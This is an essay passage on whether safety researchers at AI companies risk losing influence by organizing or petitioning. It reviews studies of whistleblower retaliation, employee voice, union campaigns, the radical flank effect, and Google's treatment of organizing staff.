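Hollander's theory gives quiet insiders a reason to be patient, but credits they never use don't change any decisions. Because Hollander was explaining how groups treat individuals, the theory also doesn't settle the main question about organizing, which is whether a petition uses up only the signers' credit or their colleagues' as well.

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford, who study organizations, noted in 1993 that top managers can attend to only a few issues at once. Other managers compete for that attention by "selling" issues. They decide how to describe an issue, whom to recruit as allies, and whether to raise it in private or in front of others. Karnofsky does something similar when he looks for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". Jailbreak defenses are fairly easy to sell this way, because a company also wants to avoid the scandal of helping a terrorist.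 Slower development is much harder to sell to a company that fears its rivals. Dutton and Ashford also treat recruiting allies as an ordinary part of selling an issue, so the line between quiet influence and organizing is less sharp than the debate about AI companies suggests.

In 1995 Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described "tempered radicals", people who are committed both to their employer and to a cause that conflicts with its culture. They often pursue small wins, which attract allies and reveal where the resistance lies without provoking a large fight. They risk gradually coming to see things as their employer does, and friends outside the company who share the cause can help prevent this. But at an AI company such ties can also make executives wary, as the account of the three fired OpenAI researchers suggests.

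### How estimates go wrong

Much of the public testimony about influence comes from people who quit, who are likely to think worse of their company than those who stay. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Such a list can show that many people lost patience, but not how often executives had followed their advice. Headlines can also exaggerate how senior a departing employee was. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, it told CNN that he had led one research team and was not the company's head of safety or in charge of its safeguards more broadly.

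Another bias worked in the opposite direction. For years, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company, so some of the most disappointed people had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

Insiders' quiet successes rarely become public. If a researcher talks a product manager out of a risky feature before it is announced, no outsider will hear of it, but her failures may come out if she resigns. So the public record probably understates insiders' influence over small decisions. It should be more reliable for large ones, because too many people would notice if a company held back a finished model for months.

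Employees who stay have reasons to overrate their influence, since a large salary from a company they consider dangerous is easier to accept if they believe they are making it safer. A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that few critics had mentioned Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage. That interest is a reason to look for confirmation from someone who has no such interest, though it does not make his account false.

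In 2024 employees of AI companies spoke privately to the team writing a report for the US State Department. Many feared they would lose their ability to influence key decisions if they blew the whistle publicly, according to one of the report's writers (Perrigo 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*). These employees assumed that they had such influence. Some may have been right, but it is easy to confuse influence with access. Someone who attends important meetings and hears news early can feel influential even if every decision would have been the same without her.

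An insider can correct for this by keeping a dated log, if the company's confidentiality rules allow it. Before each decision, she writes down what she plans to ask for and what she expects to happen if she says nothing. Afterward, she asks a colleague on the product side, who has less reason to flatter her, whether her advice made a difference. If after a year she has logged a dozen better tests but no change to a launch date, she will know that the influence she would risk by signing a petition is over testing rather than launch dates.

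## Take base rates from research on retaliation against employees who speak up

An insider who knows which decisions she influences still has to estimate how likely she is to lose that influence by objecting. Too few disputes at AI companies have become public to base the estimate on them alone, so it helps to start with a base rate, meaning how often the same thing happens in a large group of similar cases. Researchers have studied retaliation against whistleblowers since the early 1980s. Most of them define the word more broadly than newspapers do, and include employees who tell their own boss about illegal or illegitimate conduct.

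Published rates of retaliation range from 15% to more than 80%. Near and Miceli (1996), in *Whistle-Blowing*, questioned whether most whistleblowers suffer for speaking up. They complained that myths persisted partly because scholars in different fields had not combined their findings.

### Surveys of employees

The most reliable method is to pick employees at random and ask those who have reported wrongdoing what happened next, because such a sample includes people whose complaints ended quietly. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, collected questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organizations. They found that people who saw wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing or the wrongdoing was serious. In a 1986 article in the *Journal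 of Applied Psychology*, Miceli and Near found that whistleblowers were more likely to suffer retaliation if they lacked their managers' support, reported serious wrongdoing or went outside the organization.

The largest current survey is *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American nonprofit. ECI surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel between August 2022 and January 2023. In the median country, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. The rate was lowest in Brazil, at 30%, and highest in India, at 74%. It was 53% in the United States, and 49% in a later American survey of more than 2,800 employees (ECI, 2025).

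The American figures have moved too much over the years to take any one of them at face value. The retaliation rate was 15% in 2009 and 22% in 2011, according to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012). It was still 22% in 2013 but had doubled to 44% by the time of ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). For 2020, *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, quotes 79% from ECI's report of the time, but ECI's own 2023 report gives 71%. It is hard to believe that retaliation itself increased about fivefold in eleven years and then fell by a third in the next three.

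Other recent surveys give lower rates. The Institute of Business Ethics surveyed 753 British employees in 2024. Of those who had raised concerns about misconduct, 29% reported retaliation or some personal disadvantage, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*.

### Whistleblowers who became known

A second group of researchers starts from whistleblowers already known to the public or the press. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from securities lawsuits, discarded those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed each fraud. In 27 cases it was an employee.

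The whistleblower's name was public in 17 of those cases. In 14 of them (82%), the employee lost the job, quit under duress or had to accept significantly different duties. Some left their industry or their town. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said his client would never again get a job in corporate America.

The details make the 82% look less reliable. One of the 14 cases is Carl Vogel, who as the new chief executive of the telecommunications company ICG forced it to reveal its problems, resigned and was running another company within a year. Another is a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month prison sentence, which is not retaliation by an employer. If neither case counts, the share falls to 71%. One executive appears in the list under more than one company. Several whistleblowers sued for wrongful dismissal, but Dyck and his coauthors could not always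 tell whether the company had fired them for speaking up or they had spoken up in revenge for being fired.

Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe reached a similar conclusion in 1999 from surveys and interviews with American whistleblowers. They found that retaliation was severe, especially against people whose information proved significant, and that no method of disclosure reliably protected anyone. Martin and Rifkin place Rothschild and Miethe's work in a tradition that treats whistleblowing as political resistance. In that view, managers punish whistleblowers to defend their control of the organization as well as to settle a personal score, which would explain why being correct offers so little protection.

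### Why the rates differ so widely

Most of the gap between 15% and 80% can come from who enters the study. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 150 of them suffer retaliation. People who suffer are more likely to sue, talk to journalists or join a support group, so researchers find them more easily. Suppose 40% of them enter a study of known whistleblowers, but only 2% of the people who escaped retaliation do:

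| | Reported wrongdoing | Entered the study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffered retaliation | 150 | 60 |
| Did not suffer retaliation | 850 | 17 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 |
| Share who suffered | 15% | 78% |

The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such study. Selection multiplies the odds of retaliation by the ratio of the two groups' chances of entering the study. Here that ratio is 40% to 2%, or 20, so the true odds of 150 to 850 become 3,000 to 850, or 60 to 17.

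The true rate of punishment depends on how much more likely punished employees are than unpunished ones to become known by name. In the fraud cases, the odds of punishment were 14 to 3, or 82%. If punished employees were five times as likely to become known, the true rate would be about 48%. If they were 20 times as likely, it would be about 19%. Nobody knows the real ratio, so 82% can't serve as a base rate for employees in general. Dyck and colleagues also point out a bias in the other direction. These people chose to come forward, presumably because they expected to gain more than they would lose, while those who expected the worst kept quiet.

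ECI's surveys avoid this problem but have others. ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023) explains that the 46% covers 26 types of misconduct and includes anyone who perceived retaliation after "some or every" report. People who made several reports therefore had several chances to be counted. If each report carried a 15% risk of retaliation, independent of the others, someone who made four reports would have a 48% chance of experiencing it at least once (1 − 0.85⁴). ECI also changed its questions on retaliation for the last two editions and does not compare its global figures with those from before 2020. Such changes could account for much of the apparent sharp rise in American retaliation.

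The definition of retaliation is also broad. In the 2011 survey, it ranged from snubs by colleagues to harassment and pay cuts. In ECI's latest global survey, the most commonly perceived form was exclusion. Employees can mistake other things for retaliation, since a manager may leave someone out of a meeting for no reason, and they can miss real retaliation, such as a promotion that was quietly withdrawn.

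On the other hand, ECI surveyed only people who had a job of at least 20 hours a week, which excluded anyone who had lost a job for speaking up and not found another. Surveys of this kind are poor at measuring dismissal, the form of retaliation that studies of known whistleblowers probably exaggerate most.

Even an accurate count of what happened to whistleblowers would not show how much of it happened because they spoke up, since some would have lost their jobs anyway. Dyck and his coauthors made the right kind of comparison for outside auditors. In an ordinary year, 5% of large companies changed their auditor. The figure was about 14% at companies with a fraud that someone else exposed, and 50%, or 8 of 16, where the auditor had exposed the fraud. The 50% should be compared with the 14% rather than the 5%, because an exposed fraud upsets a company's relations with its auditor whoever exposes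 it. Studies of employees rarely include an equivalent group, such as colleagues who saw the same wrongdoing and kept silent.

A reasonable starting estimate is that an employee of a large American company who reports serious misconduct internally has a 20% to 50% chance of experiencing something she would regard as retaliation. Her chance of dismissal must be lower. Someone who publicly accuses her employer of fraud under her own name should expect worse, and the studies of known whistleblowers are more relevant to her.

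### What makes retaliation more likely

Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) observed in *Why good guys finish last* that researchers had done relatively little work on the conditions under which retaliation occurs. Still, the evidence is much better for some predictors of retaliation than for others.

Weak support from managers and colleagues is the best-established predictor of retaliation. The 1986 study found this link, and *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (2008) found it for both men and women. It also fits the broadest review of the field, *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (2005), in which Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. They concluded that an employee's situation might predict retaliation better than personal characteristics do.

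ECI's figures seem to show the same pattern, but they are weaker evidence than they look. *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (ECI, 2024) reports that 22% of people who reported misconduct perceived retaliation where managers did little to suppress speaking up, compared with 59% where managers did a great deal to suppress it. But ECI's measure of suppression includes supervisors who tolerate retaliation, so the two figures would differ even if the workplaces were otherwise the same. The same employees also described both their managers and their own treatment. The 2008 study has a related problem, because it associates retaliation with bad relations between whistleblower and supervisor, and a supervisor who retaliates is by definition not supportive.

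Employees who report more serious wrongdoing fairly consistently face more retaliation, probably because managers have more to lose from a serious charge. The 1986 study and Rothschild and Miethe both linked more important disclosures to worse treatment, although the 2008 study found the link only for women. Safety staff therefore face the most risk when they raise the most important concerns.

In the 1986 study, employees who went outside their organization suffered more retaliation. Going outside surely provokes retaliation sometimes, but people often turn to a regulator or journalist only after managers have ignored or punished them. In the 2008 study, women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to go outside the next time. So some of the correlation exists because retaliation leads people to go outside, and the studies cannot separate the two effects. If Rothschild and Miethe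 are right, employees who stay inside can suffer retaliation too.

The evidence that low standing invites retaliation is mixed. In the 2008 study, men with low standing were more likely to face retaliation, but INFORMS, the professional society that published the study, noted that even considerable power within the organization did not protect women. *Correlates of Whistle-Blowers' Perceptions of Organizational Retaliation* (Parmerlee, Near and Jensen, 1982), an older survey of people who had filed complaints of employment discrimination, found that organizations were more likely to retaliate against those they valued for their age, experience or education. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation for a report or had seen someone else suffer for one, compared with 16% of employees. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that seniority makes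 people safe, though it doesn't prove that board members run a greater risk themselves, because they hear about more disputes.

### How managers treat ordinary disagreement

Most safety staff will argue that a test was too easy or that a launch should wait, but will never report a crime. Researchers, following Hirschman, call such arguments "voice." A manager can penalize voice in ways an employee wouldn't report in a survey of retaliation.

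In 2012, Ethan Burris used one field study and two experiments to compare how managers respond to employees who press for changes to existing practice ("challenging voice") and employees who defend or reinforce it ("supportive voice"). Managers rated the challengers as worse performers, endorsed their ideas less, and saw them as more threatening and less loyal. Because Burris controlled how employees spoke up in the experiments, the lower ratings there cannot simply reflect weaker work by challengers. His result is therefore firmer than most findings about retaliation, although he measured managers' opinions rather than job losses.

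His result complicates the case for working quietly. A researcher who argues privately against a launch is also challenging her manager, so she may already look less loyal. The relevant loss of influence from organizing is only what it adds to that penalty. A quiet insider who faces no penalty may have avoided it by asking only for things managers already wanted.

A 2007 study by James Detert and Ethan Burris covered 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. Employees who considered their manager open to ideas spoke up more, largely because they felt safer doing so. The relationship was strongest among the best performers. If it holds at AI companies, a leader who becomes less open after a petition could lose advice from the best researchers first, including those who never signed. But Detert and Burris did not test what happens when a manager becomes less open, and open managers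 may attract employees who already tend to speak up.

According to the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, David Mayer and his coauthors found that supervisors and coworkers together play a critical role in whether an employee reports wrongdoing, contrary to the common belief that it depends on the employee's own character.

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 study of why people stay silent at work. Most could recall a worry that they had kept from their superiors. They were afraid of being seen as troublemakers and of damaging relationships they valued, and many thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample is too small to establish how common each reason is. In the British survey of 2024, 40% cited the risk to their job as a deterrent to speaking up and 42% doubted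 that their organization would act, which suggests that fear and futility are about equally important.

People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behavior. In Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, one-third said that fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. A law firm commissioned the survey, so the result calls for some caution. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that the factors researchers study are more closely related to people's intention to blow the whistle than to whether they do so. Counting the colleagues who say they would object or sign a letter may therefore be a poor way to predict how many will.

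### What applies to scarce, highly paid researchers

The research on employee voice probably carries over best to AI companies. It deals with disagreements about how to do the work, as most safety advice does, and AI executives have no obvious reason to welcome a challenge more than other managers do. Many of these companies have a tradition of open argument, though, so the penalty could be smaller. The fraud studies carry over less well. An accusation of fraud can send an executive to prison, whereas a researcher who wants another month of testing is usually objecting to something lawful. That makes her less of a threat, but it may also give her less legal protection if her manager retaliates.

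A leading researcher's skills are scarce and expensive to replace, which should make a company reluctant to lose her. But her criticism is also more credible and more damaging than a junior colleague's, which gives managers a stronger reason to contain it. The 1982 study suggests that this reason can outweigh their reluctance to lose her. A company that needs her skills but dislikes her opinions can compromise by keeping her and no longer consulting her.

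For this reason, dismissals are the wrong thing to count. Exclusion, the form of retaliation that employees perceive most often, would have little effect on a safety researcher's income but would take away much of her influence, because she advises on decisions that other people make. In the 2008 study, 15% of people who had suffered retaliation mentioned poor performance appraisals, and 14% mentioned closer scrutiny by management. For a researcher with offers from several rival companies, a poor appraisal may matter much less than losing her place in the meeting where executives discuss a release.

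An AI researcher who loses her job can expect to recover better than most of the whistleblowers in the fraud cases did. Financial analysts are a partial parallel. Dyck and his coauthors found that half of the 20 analysts who exposed a fraud were already "All Stars" in an industry ranking, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. None of the 20 moved to a less prestigious group of banks over the next two years. People with strong reputations can apparently speak up without much harm to their careers. But these analysts exposed fraud at companies they covered, not at the banks that employed them, so they resemble outside evaluators more than insiders. An AI researcher who criticizes her own employer must look for work among a handful of competitors, whose executives may wonder whether she would criticize them next.

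Financial incentives also differ at AI companies. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and two whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million or more. In health care, where such rewards are common, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and his coauthors found no evidence that the legal protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led more employees to come forward. A safety researcher who objects to a release can expect no reward, and the more stock she holds, the more she may lose if her criticism hurts the company.

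All of these studies follow the person who spoke up and don't measure whether managers also became warier of her friends and teammates, so they can't show how much spillover to expect. Managers may also respond differently to a group's demand than to an individual's.

According to ECI, most retaliation begins within three weeks of a report, but it can continue to emerge over the following 12 months, which suggests waiting about a year before judging. An immediate firing would be visible in the record of 2026, but a slow loss of invitations, projects and promotions might not be. By early December, only about three months had passed since the Anthropic employees publicly endorsed Jacob Coxon's concerns in September 2026. If they still have their jobs, that is encouraging, but it is too soon to conclude that speaking up has not harmed them.

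## Ask how managers respond when employees speak as a group

Managers might treat the signers of a petition better than a lone critic, or worse.

Managers find a group harder to dismiss than an individual. An executive can blame one researcher's memo on a personality clash, but that is harder when forty people make the same complaint. Punishing the group would also do the company more harm. It can reassign one specialist's work, but if it fires most of its alignment team, it may have nobody left who can do it. The signers also share the risk, at least if management can't pick out a ringleader.

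Support from colleagues may also make people more willing to speak up. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, which used data on US federal employees and an experiment with written scenarios, reports that people in close-knit groups were more likely to report wrongdoing by an outsider, because they expected their colleagues to back them. But they were less likely to report members of their own group. A close-knit safety team might therefore object readily to a product launch but say less about flaws in its own tests.

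On the other hand, managers may see a collective demand as a contest over who runs the company. *The Career Consequences of Workplace Protest Participation*, a study of protest among American football players, explains why leaders tend to regard protest at work as disruptive. Protest takes time and attention from the job, brings political conflict into the workplace and may put off customers. Because it is unauthorized, it also challenges leaders' authority and may encourage others to protest. A private memo does very little of this. A petition also lets management act against the signers as a group, since an executive can check the names before deciding who joins a sensitive project.

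### Comparisons of group and individual requests

Few studies directly compare how managers respond to employees who speak as individuals and those who speak for a group. Nieberle and Fladerer write in *Voice Echoes* that scholars have studied constructive employee voice for 50 years but only recently turned to its consequences. In a small experiment described in *How Should We Speak*, Cheung and Liu asked 99 undergraduates to imagine that they were managers. In one scenario, a bus company employee spoke up a few days before new routes were due to start. Some students read that the employee spoke as an individual, and others read that the employee spoke for a group.

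Cheung and Liu expected the group to do better, but the students' agreement with the idea averaged 5.62 out of 7 for the individual and 5.43 for the group, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. A second scenario, about a student charity event, showed no clear difference. Speaking as a group also had no clear effect in either scenario on how much the students liked the employee or how they rated the employee's performance. One limitation is that the students had no real authority to lose. The experiment also had only about 50 people on each side, enough to reliably detect a gap of nearly half a point or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest advantage or penalty for groups.

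How the employee framed the issue mattered more. In the bus scenario, students rated the performance of employees who proposed an improvement at 5.47 on average, compared with 5.00 for those who warned of a problem. Much safety advice consists of warnings. If real managers react the same way, organizers might gain more by adding a workable alternative to their petition, such as a limited release with extra monitoring, than by collecting a few more signatures.

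There is much more research on how people try to influence each other at work. *How do I get my way?* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2017) combined 49 samples, with 8,987 participants, to compare 11 tactics. Only rational persuasion, which means using facts and logical argument, had consistently good results. Pressure, meaning demands, threats and constant reminders, had bad results on average. Coalition, or enlisting other people to help persuade someone, had neither clearly good nor clearly bad results. So enlisting allies may not harm a request, but threats probably do. This distinction matters for petitions, which can be reasoned requests or ultimatums. However, people often turn to pressure after persuasion has failed, which would make pressure look less effective than it is.

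### What employers do during union drives

Union elections provide far more evidence about how employers respond to organized staff. In the United States, a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board, supervises these votes. For *No Holds Barred* (2009), Bronfenbrenner drew a random sample of 1,004 elections from 1999 to 2003, each with at least 50 eligible voters, and surveyed the lead union organizers in 562 of them. The organizers reported that employers fired workers in 34% of the elections and threatened to close all or part of the workplace in 57%.

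Bronfenbrenner directs labor education research at Cornell University and wants stronger protection for unions. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for higher labor standards, published her study jointly with a group that promotes unions. Her data also come from organizers, who are one side of the dispute. She argues that employers are unlikely to admit in a survey to breaking the law, and that labor board records and newspaper reports have repeatedly confirmed what organizers told her. Still, unions filed formal charges in only about 40% of the elections. She attributes this to weak penalties, fear of retaliation and the delays that charges cause, but organizers may also have exaggerated what employers did.

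In testimony to Congress, Bronfenbrenner (2022), in *In Solidarity*, presented preliminary results from a similar survey about 286 elections between 2016 and mid-2021. The tactics had changed considerably:

| What organizers said the employer did | 1999–2003 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fired union activists | 34% | 14% |
| Harassed or disciplined activists in other ways | 41% | 25% |
| Threatened to close all or part of the workplace | 57% | 39% |
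| Used one-on-one meetings to ask workers about union support | 63% | 39% |
| Put workers under surveillance | 14% | 32% |
| Promised improvements | 46% | 43% |
| Ran no campaign against the union | 3% | 13% |

Employers may not have become more tolerant. Bronfenbrenner thinks that unions moved away from manufacturers and other hostile employers toward nonprofits, media companies and businesses that customers could restrain. Her earlier sample also included only groups of at least 50 voters, but she mentions no such limit for the later one, and small groups may provoke less opposition. The reported increase in surveillance is probably an underestimate, because workers don't notice all of it.

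The Economic Policy Institute's *Unlawful* (2019) uses official records instead of organizers' memories. It covers 3,620 elections and election petitions from 2016 and 2017, which the institute matched to charges against employers with the same name, city and state. Employers were charged with breaking federal law in 41.5% of cases. They were charged with illegally firing someone in 19.9% of cases, and with illegal firing or other retaliation in 29.6%. In completed elections with more than 60 eligible voters, 54.4% of employers were charged with a violation.

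These are accusations, and the institute uses them to argue for a bill that would strengthen unions. In Bronfenbrenner's earlier sample, 45% of charges ended in a settlement or a ruling for the union. The narrower firing figure, 19.9%, is higher than the 14% that organizers reported for roughly the same years. This may be partly because the institute included petitions that unions later withdrew. Unions may have withdrawn some of these because the employer had already frightened workers off. The institute's matching method could also pick up charges unrelated to the election. The institute later published another fact sheet on the same subject but withdrew it over inaccurate data (*EPI retracts fact sheet on employer violations in union elections*).

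These percentages count elections rather than people, so a typical participant's risk was much lower. In the earlier survey, employers that fired activists fired 2.38 people on average. Multiplying that by the 34% of elections with such firings gives about 0.8 firings per election. The groups had 50 or more eligible workers, so the average worker's risk was below 2%. The risk fell mainly on people employers saw as activists. If a drive had ten visible leaders and the employer fired only leaders, each would have had about an 8% chance of being fired.

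Union drives also show how a response to organizers can affect everyone else. Employers in the later survey required workers to attend anti-union meetings in 75% of elections, whatever the workers thought of the union. In a drive at a Kentucky plant in 2000, the union accused managers at Earthgrains, a baking company, of showing workers a list of how their colleagues would supposedly vote. Earthgrains' history of stable relations with unions did not prevent this dispute. But when employers promised improvements to defeat a union, workers who had taken no part in the drive also stood to gain.

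Employees who petition about one product launch are asking for less than a union, which seeks a lasting contract and a permanent share in decisions. Managers would therefore probably treat a petition less harshly than the figures for union drives suggest. AI researchers are also harder to replace than most workers in union elections. But a company might lose far more money by postponing its main product than by granting a modest raise.

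The law may protect researchers less than its wording suggests. An employer that illegally fires someone for union activity pays no fine and owes only back pay, minus what the worker has since earned elsewhere. If a fired researcher quickly joined a rival at the same salary, her former company would owe her very little. Enforcement has also weakened. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that the labor board dismissed 34.7% of unions' charges against employers between January 2025 and late April 2026, up 14.2 percentage points from 2024. After President Trump fired a board member, the board also spent 345 days with too few members to issue rulings.

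### Activism inside companies

Many employees campaign for a cause without forming a union. In a 2016 review of research on activism in and around organizations, Forrest Briscoe and Abhinav Gupta distinguished insiders from outside campaigners. Insiders know how their company makes decisions and whom they need to persuade, but they depend on it for their pay and careers. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why anger gets in the way of employee activism*, Katherine DeCelles, Scott Sonenshein and Brayden King found that anger does not mobilize insiders in the way it mobilizes outside activists. This may be partly because of insiders' position in the company.

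Quiet methods seem to account for most of what insiders achieve. Briscoe said that 90% of the workplace changes in his research came about through less visible persuasion, according to AAWA, an association for animal welfare professionals. That figure doesn't show that persuasion is more likely to work, because people also use it far more often. For example, if 90 of 950 quiet attempts and 10 of 50 public ones succeeded, quiet persuasion would account for 90% of the changes, but its success rate would be about 9%, compared with 20% for public pressure.

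Whether employees organize depends partly on who runs the company. In *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure for Social Activists*, Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) proposed that employees treat a chief executive's politics as a sign of whether activism is worth the trouble. They found that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender employee groups at large American companies were more likely to form under liberal chief executives. Employees apparently prefer to organize where they expect a sympathetic hearing. Recorded cases of mild responses to organizing may therefore come mostly from tolerant companies and be a poor guide to how a hostile one would respond.

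An employer's sympathy for a cause also seems to affect what happens to employees after they protest. In 2016 some players in the National Football League began kneeling during the national anthem in solidarity with the Black Lives Matter movement. *The Career Consequences of Workplace Protest Participation* reports that protesters were more likely than other players to leave their teams. The link was weaker at teams whose managers, personnel decision makers, owners and customers were more sympathetic to the cause. Protesters who changed teams were also more likely than other players to move to sympathetic ones.

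Football players, like AI researchers, are scarce and highly paid, and a handful of rival employers compete for them. Their protests were public, and detailed performance statistics made it possible to compare protesters with similar players who stood. But leaving a team isn't always a punishment, since some players may have wanted to go. The players were also protesting racism in American society, so a team could sympathize without changing how it played football. A petition against an AI company's launch schedule challenges the company's own plans, and an executive may resent it even if she shares her staff's fears.

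*Embedded Activism to Develop Climate Solutions* (Schifeling, 2025) notes that employees bring their ties to social movements into their companies and often draw their concerns from those movements. Managers may therefore judge safety staff partly by what outside campaigners do.

### The radical flank effect

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and the flank's influence on how people receive the moderates is called the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals do. In a 1984 study, Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate civil rights groups in the United States grew as more militant groups became prominent. It's hard to tell from such history what caused what, since some activists turn militant because moderates are already winning support.

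Experiments can separate the two. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) recruited 1,116 Americans online and told them about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that it blocked traffic, threw animals' blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The researchers also varied whether the first group wanted kinder farming or a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

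Support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 out of 7 when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. A second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, gave a similar result. Support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 when the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars, and 69 when both groups were peaceful. When the first group was radical, participants were also more willing to attend the moderates' events or sign their petitions, and no less supportive of climate policies in general.

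The moderates' gain in support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. In the first, the group that used radical tactics lost roughly four times as much support as the moderates gained. The data fit a contrast effect, in which participants identified more with the moderates, who seemed less extreme beside the radicals. The researchers measured these reactions but did not manipulate them, so this explanation is less certain than the gain itself.

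Support for the moderate climate group rose when the first group threw stones, but not when it demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year. If the same holds inside a company, a polite petition with a sweeping demand would do little to make quieter colleagues look moderate. But an executive may care much more about the demand than members of the public did, because they lose nothing by reading about it, while she has to consider what her company would lose by meeting it.

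### When a campaign would help quiet insiders, and when it would taint them

Simpson and colleagues measured public support, and none of their participants had to decide whom to hire, promote or trust with confidential information. They warn that their design favored contrast between the moderates and the radicals, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With more time in between, impressions of the radicals might have spread to the moderates. Opponents who convince people that the groups are closely connected could weaken or reverse the benefit to the moderates.

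A quiet insider is most likely to benefit from a campaign when managers can tell her apart from the campaigners and need someone to negotiate with. Suppose a public letter demands that a company stop training its next model. An executive who wants the dispute to end may reconsider a researcher's six-month-old request for better monitoring because it now looks like an easy compromise. The researcher gains only if her request differs from the letter's and she can still raise it with the executive.

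The same letter could damage her standing if executives suspect she helped write it or told the organizers about the model. Ties within the safety community make that suspicion plausible. Executives who want to discredit a campaign also have a reason to treat everyone who shares its concerns as part of it. Unlike the people in the experiments, executives are the campaign's targets, so they may worry more about who will leak next than about who seems reasonable.

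She could try to protect herself by criticizing the organizers, which Simpson and colleagues suggest would sharpen the contrast between her and them. But she might lose her colleagues' trust and give management an argument against the campaign. Her past work with the executives probably protects her better. A job applicant who once worked with one of the organizers has no such protection, and could lose the chance of an interview because of the same campaign that gets her a hearing.

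## Compare how Google, Amazon and Microsoft treated organizing staff

Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with the AI companies for engineers, and Google owns one of those companies, DeepMind. All three have dismissed employees who campaigned against company practices. Amazon dismissed two climate organizers in 2020 and settled in 2021. Microsoft dismissed employees in 2025 in a dispute over its contracts with Israel. Google's record is the most useful for comparison because it goes back to 2018, includes large concessions, and includes a legal case that exposed some of management's private planning.

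### The drone contract and the walkout

In September 2017 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI to analyze drone footage under Project Maven. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, according to Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018). Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She also said it would not pursue similar ones, according to a staff email quoted in Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

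This is the best-known victory for organized tech workers, but Google's concession was limited. It kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019, and Greene reminded staff that the deal had only been for 18 months. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that her division was also still seeking a Pentagon cloud contract worth billions of dollars.

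In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment and its policies on equity and transparency. A week later, Google announced changes to its harassment policies, according to TechSpot. The following April, two of the seven organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

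Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would be demoted and lose half of the staff who reported to her. When she complained to human resources, her manager began to ignore her and gave her work to other people. Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. In April 2019 Google disbanded an outside AI ethics council after employees objected to one of its members. Whittaker wrote that the company then told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded.

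Google denied retaliating and said it regularly reorganizes teams and reassigns people. Fortune (2019) reported that roughly 10,000 employees watched a town hall about the accusations.

Of these cases, the one Whittaker describes is closest to what safety staff fear. By her account, Google tried to take away the work through which she influenced the company, though it did not dismiss her. Two other AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, later left Google after disputes with management. People whose job was to find fault with Google's technology seem to have been vulnerable there, whether or not they had led a walkout.

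### The dismissals of 2019

In September 2019 Google settled complaints that it had stifled dissent, including one from a man who said it had fired him for being an outspoken conservative. It agreed to remind employees of their legal rights and tell them it would not retaliate against anyone who exercised those rights, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

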